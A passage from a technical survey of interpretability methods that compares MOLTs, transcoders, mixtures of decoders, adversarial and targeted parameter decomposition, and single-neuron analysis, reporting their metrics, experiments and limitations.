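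Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of matching sizes to imitate the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each step up in scale doubled both the number of weights and the length of training, which quadrupled the computation. The smallest MOLTs had lower squared error at every active count than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Those transcoders had about 10 million features. The smallest MOLTs had a thirty-second as many weights, or fewer than 4,000 maps at the ranks given above. Transcoders also improved less with each step up in scale, though the researchers say poor tuning might explain this.

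Counting active units again favours the design with larger units. The maps have an average rank of 83, and a map of that rank has about as many weights as 83 transcoder features. Higher-rank maps are active more often, so the typical active map is larger still. Ten active maps therefore involve at least as many weights as several hundred active features. MOLTs do save training computation, but Lindsey and colleagues do not compare the two designs at equal numbers of active weights, which would show whether MOLTs are also sparser.

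### Comparing responses with Jacobians

Two layers can give the same output on an input but respond differently when it changes. Suppose a layer computes f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) and its imitation computes g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 1). Both give (1, 1) on the input (1, 1), but only f responds to a change in x₂. Lindsey and colleagues test for such differences with the Jacobian correlation:

correlation = ⟨J, Ĵ⟩ / (‖J‖ ‖Ĵ‖)

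J is the Jacobian of the original layer and Ĵ that of the replacement. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. In the example, J has ones along its diagonal and Ĵ has a single 1, so the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. The final score is the average correlation over many inputs.

In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, MOLTs scored substantially higher on the Jacobian test than transcoders with the same active count. Larger transcoders scored lower than smaller ones, even though larger dictionaries usually reconstruct outputs better. MOLTs' scores were more stable. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet run the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results for error and for Jacobians come from different models.

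Some of the advantage follows from rank alone, because a MOLT's Jacobian can have a rank as high as the ranks of its active maps added together. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the highest score that any Jacobian of rank K can reach:

√((σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …))

Here σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of J, from largest to smallest. They measure how strongly the layer responds along each of its main directions. If they are 4, 2, 2 and 1, a Jacobian of rank 1 can score at most √(16/25), or 0.8, compared with 0.5 if all four are equal. The rank limit is therefore severe only for layers whose response is spread over many directions.

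Their results for Gemma 3, published in October 2026, suggest that rank is only part of the problem with transcoders. In a late layer of the 4B model, a transcoder's Jacobian correlation was about 0.3. Keeping only K of the layer's own neurons, where K is the transcoder's number of active features, also limits the rank to K, but in late layers this scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders and came most of the way to the ceiling. So transcoders could match the layer's responses much better at the same rank. Nearly all of the transcoders' score came from features that closely matched a single neuron, and the remaining features together scored only about 0.05.

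The Jacobian correlation covers only very small changes to the input, so it may miss differences that appear when researchers remove a feature or add a large steering vector. It also ignores overall scale, so a replacement whose responses were all half as strong as the original's would score a perfect 1. A few strong responses can also dominate the correlation. In many layers of Gemma 3, fewer than ten neurons or features dominated it until Shabalin and Piotrowski rescaled the output.

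They also tested whether linear maps help a sparse layer preserve the model's predictions. Starting from a layer's most active neurons and a trained linear correction, they added a skip matrix, and then an extra rank-1 term that each active neuron switches on. These additions reduced the squared error but did not bring the predictions closer to the original model's, although the training objective included both. MxDs improved both error and predictions. Lindsey and colleagues report error and Jacobians for MOLTs but not the effect on predictions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement affects the model's output.

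### What is inside a map

The gates of a MOLT are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the text that activates the gates and found that some in early layers respond to particular tokens, while some in later layers respond to more abstract context. One high-rank map was active on full stops and another on Spanish text.

Working out what a map does once its gate is open proved harder. A map has no fixed writing direction, so one has to ask which features it turns into which others. Lindsey and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream before the layer and another on the stream after it. For an earlier feature that writes along w and a later one that reads along r, the strength of the connection through map t is

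r · Uₜ Vₜ w

This is a virtual weight with a matrix in the middle. For the clock map above, w = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) give a strength of 1, because the map turns 0 into 3. In practice, the strongest connections were hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues suspect this is due to interference, in which overlapping feature directions create large virtual weights between unrelated features.

They had more success looking at one prompt at a time, because they only had to consider features that were active together. They drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and labelled each link with the maps it runs through. Some maps performed recognisable operations, but many links ran through maps whose gates respond to common words such as "is" or "Assistant", and others were redundant. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a map whose gate also responds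 to France.

A more informative map would have a gate that opens when the context requires a capital, and would turn France into Paris, Japan into Tokyo and so on. Its gate would identify an operation that applies to many inputs. A gate for France adds nothing to what the "France" feature already shows, and it doesn't show whether the matrix gets from the country to its capital by a general rule or from a list of facts about France.

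### Fewer experts with more inside them

The three designs divide a layer's work differently between gates, experts and shared parts. Here d is the length of the residual stream.

| | Transcoder feature | MxD expert | MOLT map |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds when active | A multiple of a fixed vector | A rescaled copy of a shared dense output | A low-rank matrix applied to x |
| Weights of its own, besides the gate | d | d | 2rd, with r from 32 to 512 |
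| Highest rank of one unit | 1 | d | r |
| Part shared by all units | None | A full dense layer | None |

In a transcoder, the active features and their strengths determine the whole output. The list of active experts in an MxD or a MOLT leaves more to explain. In an MxD, the unexplained part is mostly the shared dense layer, which the decomposition was meant to break up, whereas in a MOLT it is spread over separate matrices that can at least be studied one by one. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank maps have more narrowly defined roles than MxD experts, but say this needs a proper comparison.

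Training can also push a MOLT to combine unrelated operations in one map. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate's activation by the norm ‖Uₜ Vₜ‖, which grows only with the square root of the rank. Suppose sixteen maps of rank 32 always open together with an activation of 1, act on separate directions and stretch each direction by a factor s. With an L1 penalty, their total penalty is 16 · s√32, or about 91s. A single map of rank 512 could perform the same operations with a penalty of s√512, or about 23s, and would lower the active count from sixteen to one. Training therefore favors merging maps that fire together, even if they share only a trigger. Grouping neurons by co-activation can also combine unrelated operations, but the individual neurons can still be examined separately.

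Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, makes each expert a single neuron without an activation function. Each expert is therefore a linear map of rank 1, and a gate selects a tiny fraction of them for each input. Schug trains networks with these experts from the start and reports gains in both interpretability and performance for a given amount of computation. Because the experts are part of the network itself, researchers can study its circuits without fitting a replacement layer.

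## Splitting the weights into components

Transcoders, Mixtures of Decoders and MOLTs all replace the original layer with a newly trained one, which can often compute functions that the original architecture cannot. The experts they find may therefore exist only in the replacement. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem by splitting the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Switching off some components gives a different set of weights for the same architecture. The approach also works on any weight matrix, including those in attention layers, which transcoders leave intact.

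There are many ways to split a matrix. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix I, which returns its input unchanged, equals both

I = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

and

I = ½ (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½ (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the input with its second vector and multiplies its first vector by the result. On the input (1, 0), only one term of the first split gives a nonzero output, while both terms of the second do. The reverse is true on (1, 1). If a network's inputs always lie along the axes, the first split is the better description, because fewer terms matter on each input. Parameter decomposition searches for such a split across all the network's matrices together, and determines whether a term matters by its effect on the network's final output.

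### From attributions to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so storing 100 components of a model with 67 million weights would take 6.7 billion numbers. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then ran only the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to match the original output. It also penalised the total rank of the active components, to keep the description of the components used on each input as short as possible.

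This procedure has two weaknesses. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. The method also checks only what happens when all the low-scoring components are removed together, and their effects may cancel out.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later in 2025, restricts each component to a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, which takes far less memory. It also trains a second network to estimate which components matter, and tests the estimates by removing random amounts of the others. Researchers applied this method and its predecessor mainly to toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most harmful removals and a penalty on components that matter too often. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first of the three to decompose a complete language model.

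### How the adversarial version works

For each weight matrix W, VPD writes

W = Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ + Δ

Component i projects the input onto vᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows them to separate mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the components leave out, so by definition the components and Δ add up to exactly the original matrix.

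The second network reads the model's activations at every layer and position. At each position, it gives each component an importance gᵢ between 0 (removable, wholly or in part) and 1 (essential). The remainder always has an importance of 0.

To test these values, the method multiplies each component by a mask

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) sᵢ

where sᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. The mask therefore lies between gᵢ and 1. If gᵢ is 1, the component stays at full strength. If gᵢ is 0.4, it can drop to 40%, and if gᵢ is 0, it can disappear. The masked matrix is

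W′ = Σᵢ mᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ

and the model should make the same predictions with W′ as with W for every choice of the sᵢ. There are far too many choices to check, so training samples them in two ways. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

- The stochastic loss draws each sᵢ at random and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones.
- The adversarial loss measures the same thing after gradient ascent has adjusted the sᵢ to make the predictions as bad as possible.
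- The minimality loss adds up gᵢᵖ over all components and positions, so that few components count as important. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a plain count.
- The frequency loss makes each use of a component more expensive if the component is important on many inputs.
- A penalty on the squared entries of Δ keeps the remainder small.

The stochastic and adversarial losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

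### Why every combination has to work

Suppose two components are marked as unused, but one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. The decomposition would pass a test that only removes them together. VPD also removes them separately, which changes the output, so the second network has to mark both as important. That raises the minimality loss, so a decomposition without the cancelling pair would score better.

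The same example shows why random removals are not enough. If the two components have random masks s₁ and s₂, the output is off by 5(s₁ − s₂). The squared error averages 25/6, or about 4.2, but reaches 25 in the worst case. With thousands of components, random errors tend to average out, so random draws rarely come close to the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversarial loss were much more vulnerable to a deliberate search for harmful masks.

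Requiring every combination to work also rules out a form of memorisation. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, built to give the right output on that text, with all the other components marked as unused there. Running only that text's component would match the original network's output perfectly, even though the components had nothing to do with how the network works. VPD would reject this decomposition because switching on some of the supposedly unused components would ruin the output.

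If a decomposition passes the strict test, explanations of individual inputs can be combined. The components that matter on one text, together with those that matter on another, should still give the right output on both, because the components that don't matter on a text can be set to any strength without making its output wrong. In principle, researchers could build up an account of the whole network this way.

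The strict test should also prevent the feature splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half to four times as many available components as in their main experiment. The number of components that mattered at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The number of experts VPD finds therefore depends much less on the size the researcher chooses than the number of transcoder features does.

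### How one component can hide several circuits

Restricting components to rank one keeps them simple, but two unrelated mechanisms can still merge if they write along the same direction:

u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The sum is again a rank-one matrix. The same happens if they read along the same direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theoretical construction that fits 64 small circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Each circuit uses rank-one matrices, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share exactly the same neurons at one end, so the matrices of a group sum to a single rank-one matrix. Eight merged components can therefore replace all 64 circuits. The minimality loss does not favor separating them, because one component matters on each input either way.

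The frequency loss is meant to break this tie. If a component has an importance of 1 on n inputs in a batch and 0 on the rest, its frequency loss is proportional to

n log₂(1 + n)

Suppose a batch of 64 inputs uses each circuit once. A merged component matters on eight inputs and has a penalty of 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Eight separate components matter on one input each and have a total penalty of 8 log₂ 2, or 8, so separating the circuits now gives the lower penalty.

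In practice, the frequency loss may not separate all unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components in their decompositions took part in two unrelated computations, one when the component's reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and regard the rank limit and the frequency loss as proxies for it.

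### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and dense-layer matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 components had non-zero importance at each position, or eight or nine per matrix, whereas each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

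The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of components and without the remainder Δ. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Components running | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
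| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the unused components raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do make some difference. The 205 components predict text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. By this measure, the decomposition leaves out a good deal of what the model learned, although it covers every layer. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

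The adversarial test gives a less favourable result. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It reached 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unused components therefore make the model confidently wrong rather than just less certain.

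Adversarial masks can still help check explanations of a single prediction. Given a short mathematical expression with an open angle bracket, the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. Removing certain attention components in the second layer cut this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same components from a smaller set they had selected to explain the prediction. When they switched off everything marked as unused, the probability stayed close to 1, which wrongly suggests that the attention components were unnecessary. When they used adversarial masks instead, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

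### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four dense layers with sparse versions and measured the increase in prediction loss. At the same sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer output or active parameters. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output.

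They next trained transcoders to preserve the final predictions too, giving each one either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD, with the best transcoder result where training and test conditions match.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with errors passed on |
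|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's general advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested under the condition they were trained for. But the transcoders fail badly under the other condition, while VPD's performance hardly changes. A transcoder trained with errors passed on has evidently learned to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original layer doesn't do. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's somewhat higher loss as the expected result of not learning such corrections.

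That seems a reasonable reading of the transcoder results, but VPD's stability is weaker evidence that it is faithful. VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices, so it covers situations that resemble both test conditions, while each of these transcoders was trained in only one. Training a transcoder on a mixture of the two would show how much of the difference comes from this variety. Transcoders trained to replace one layer at a time offer a partial comparison. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted alone and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together, so they were less stable than VPD but much more stable than the other transcoders.

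### Attention components and a hand edit

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which scores how much the current position should draw on every earlier one. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but a model may spread one behaviour over several of them. VPD's components can span all the heads in a layer. If x is the vector at the current position and x′ the vector at an earlier one, a head's score, apart from a constant scaling factor, is

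score = Σᵢⱼ (vᵢ · x)(uᵢ · R uⱼ)(vⱼ · x′)

Here i indexes the components of the query matrix, which reads the current position, and j indexes the components of the key matrix, which reads the earlier position. The directions uᵢ and uⱼ include only the parts that belong to this head, and the rotation R depends on the distance between the positions. The score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of components.

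In the second layer, none of the query or key components was confined to a single head. One pair interacted most strongly at short distances, in several heads. Removing its contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. This is good evidence that the model implements one behaviour across heads. However, the two components matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they are not sparse and resemble the shared experts in converted models.

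Because the components are pieces of the model's real weights, researchers can edit the model by changing a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They changed one component's writing direction to promote the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

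They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small update to a weight matrix. A LoRA update trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The edit confirms that at least one component has roughly the effect its activations suggest. But the researchers chose the task because the model had components devoted to it, so the edit provides little evidence about how reliably other components could be edited.

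### How much robustness to require

A perfectly strict adversarial test might reject a correct decomposition, because in a network with many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1 in either direction, which the network can tolerate. If an adversarial search removes only the negative contributions, the total becomes about 5 and the output changes drastically, even though none of these circuits was doing anything useful.

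To stop the search from exploiting noise in this way, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same values of sᵢ for every text in an evaluation batch. Noise that happens to line up on one text should not line up on the others, but a flaw in the decomposition should affect many texts. They suggest judging robustness by the removals researchers would plausibly want to make. For example, if someone deletes the components for biology, the model should behave as before on texts about other subjects.

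This objection to demanding complete robustness is sensible, but it probably doesn't justify a divergence of 25. That figure comes from values shared across 128 passages, which suggests the kind of systematic failure the test is meant to catch. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible. But they have no threshold for how much robustness is enough, so for now the test can only show which decompositions are more robust than others.

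Bushnaq and colleagues assume from the start that the network is modular, and the method does not independently establish this. Their results support the assumption to some extent, because a non-modular network should predict text poorly with only 2% of its components. But the remaining losses could mean either that the method found the wrong components or that the network lacks clean divisions.

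VPD treats components as mostly either needed or not, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that real components affect the output by varying amounts. They propose replacing the single importance value g with a sliding cut-off, which would give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. On that view, the figure of 205 active components depends on how much error is considered acceptable as well as on the model.

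Different runs of VPD also found only partly similar components. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole components, which combine both directions, the similarity was only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful.

### Decomposing only what matters for a task

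VPD takes a lot of computation. The network that estimates importance has eight layers and, from its published dimensions, about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being analysed. It was trained on roughly 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The masked passes through the language model and the adversarial search require further computation.

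*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs. The remainder Δ can now be large and holds everything those inputs don't need. Δ always stays on for ordinary text, but an adversarial search can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the components must reproduce the network's computation there without it.

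The ordinary text is needed because a narrow set of inputs constrains the components too little. Suppose every chosen input lies along (1, 0). A component that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 7) behave identically on those inputs, but removing the second would also disturb inputs with a non-zero second entry. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, removing the resulting components did heavy damage on other inputs.

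After tests on toy models and short prompts, the researchers applied the method to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It found 1,638 components using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, with 90 active at each position. A model made only of these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language tested. Some components were surprisingly specific, such as one that affected indentation in CSS but not in Python.

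They also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, using just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components that matter for these completions, some of them specific to one prompt. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged (KL divergence below 0.01).

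A further experiment is better evidence that the components are real parts of the mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of components, each with one for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and most other predictions hardly changed. Training had not optimised the components for swapping, and the researchers tried only these two pairs. However, short memorised phrases are easy to isolate, and knowledge that a model uses in many contexts may be much harder.

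The choice of inputs affects what counts as one component. In the four-layer model, the targeted method gave 77 components for two prompts that activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. The method may merge two mechanisms that always fire together on the chosen inputs, so a targeted decomposition can look much simpler than the computation it describes.

It may also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce an answer, the minimality loss favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy model whose two attention layers had each learned to copy the same number, and confirmed that the decomposition missed many of the redundant components. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, though not in the 12-layer one. Full decompositions also have this weakness, which matters most when trying to erase a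 piece of knowledge completely.

### Using activations to guide the split

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, take a different route to larger models. VPD judges the components of an early matrix largely by their effect on the final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues instead require them to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

ŷ = Σᵢ gᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

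Each gate gᵢ is 1 when a matching feature is active in a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the components, and 0 otherwise. Every component therefore has a feature that indicates when it applies.

They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. They used up to 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active. In the main test, a language model had to pick, from five examples, the one that did not activate a given component. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

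| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-guided components | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder for the same matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD's components were close to unrecognisable in the two larger models. This may be partly due to tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD is very sensitive to the weight on the minimality loss, which usually needs adjusting for each model, but Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three. A version that adjusted the weight automatically did no better. When they also trained VPD to match the matrix's output and ignored importance values below 0.1, its scores rose to 38% in Gemma and 34% in Qwen, but no version they tried came close to the guided components.

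Cao and colleagues also deleted components from the weights to change particular features of the matrix's output. In Qwen, the intended feature's share of the total change was 6.7 times as large as with randomly chosen components, whereas deleting VPD's components did no better than random. The edits were still far from precise, because the intended feature accounted for only about 5% of the total change.

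The method scales further partly because it drops the requirement that the components sum to the original weights and the test that any combination of unused components can be removed. Cao and colleagues report that adding these requirements to the transcoder generally lowered its scores. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method in which each component uses the same direction for its gate and for reading the input. Their components are therefore closer to a replacement layer for one matrix than to pieces of the original.

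They then trained a total of 442,368 components for all 72 attention and dense-layer matrices of GPT-2 small. Deleting one pair from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern that earlier research had identified, so some components correspond to known mechanisms. But recognisable examples and local edits cannot show whether the unused components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues still think that allowing such removal could make components easier to edit independently, and leave open whether it is achievable in large models.

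## Single neurons as the sparse units

Researchers turned to learned units largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding. Several studies from 2026 challenge the second claim. If they are right, a dense layer may not need a learned decomposition, because its own neurons can serve as the experts.

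### The older case against neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) sort the older evidence into three objections to treating single neurons as the units. First, a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions of what activates it fit poorly and change with the dataset. Second, the way a model represents a concept seems to shift between layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Third, a fact seems to depend on many neurons, so no single one accounts for it.

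Early attempts to label neurons had little success. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's own estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is far higher. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The contrast with 2023 is less dramatic than it looks, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Cammarata says the figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes.

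### A gated neuron has two halves

The reason for counting the two signs separately lies in the SwiGLU layer. If g is a neuron's gate reading and u its other reading, its activation is SiLU(g) · u, and it writes that multiple of its fixed vector d. Readings of 3 and −3 give four cases:

| Gate reading g | Other reading u | Activation | What the neuron writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 | Strongly along d |
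| 3 | −3 | −8.6 | Strongly along −d |
| −3 | 3 | −0.4 | Weakly along −d |
| −3 | −3 | 0.4 | Weakly along d |

Strong activations need a positive gate reading, and the sign of u then decides which way the neuron writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the first two cases about equally common among strong activations. They also worked out which input direction each one responds to. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g · u. Its slope with respect to the input is then

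u · w_gate + g · w_up

where w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two reading vectors. If g and u are about equally large, this points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. The two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular in the models they surveyed, and so are the sum and the difference.

One gated neuron therefore behaves like two units that read unrelated directions and write opposite ones. Ranking its activations by magnitude alone mixes the inputs that trigger the two units, which could make two monosemantic units look like one polysemantic neuron.

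### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap focus on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" in two unrelated facts, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention John, but its output has a single function. Only the neuron's negative half fires with the gate open, so it contributes "John" by writing along −d, the negative of its output direction.

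Shone and Dunlap read such outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that translates a direction inside the model into the concepts it represents. Researchers compute it by averaging Jacobians over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap then test their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

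Their results address each objection. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret facts that are distributed across neurons.

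The 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron could promote one concept with its positive half and an unrelated one with its negative half without affecting the figure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the lens's average, and that an improved version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

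If the "John" neuron is treated as a gated expert, the expert is simple because the vector it writes explains what it contributes, but the gate is complicated because predicting when the neuron will fire requires a list of unrelated situations. This matters for an expert-like reading because the gate determines which experts process an input.

The practical results are similarly mixed. In their companion paper, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their triggers, descriptions and outputs, without training anything. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

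### How many neurons a token needs

Understandable neurons are of limited use if thousands of them matter on every token. Tigges and colleagues tested whether that many do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

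The choice of model matters because the router had already excluded most neurons before the pruning began. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left an always-on shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9%.

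inneratom-ai then applied this loss limit to 23 models, 17 of them dense. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons they needed rose in every family:

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
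| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These totals cover all layers, and larger models have more layers. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 62 layers, still needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, which is far too many to examine one by one. Szatkowski and colleagues found a similar number, 5,600, using a different criterion.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons activate most strongly on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on token identity.

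Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned layers much further, to only 32 to 128 neuron halves each, and still matched a model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. But without the trained linear correction, the pruned layers do worse than transcoders. The correction acts on the sum of the neurons' outputs, which effectively changes the direction in which each neuron writes, so the pruned layer keeps the original gates but not exactly the original experts. The comparison also somewhat favours neurons, because the correction's training objective includes the model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match a layer's output.

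### One job or several

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's functions by its role in the network. They trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then group these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The number of modes may differ from the number of topics that activate a neuron, because Tigges and colleagues treat similarity of meaning as secondary.

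They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- In place of the neuron's strong activations, a model supplied values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored.
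- From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a description that captured only the general topic could be enough to separate relevant passages from random ones. Simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the right activation strength at each token, and because Tigges and colleagues measure success by the simulation's effect on the model. However, the simulation covers only the range in which neurons are easiest to describe.

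Weak activations are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a judge model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit an extra passage activated. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

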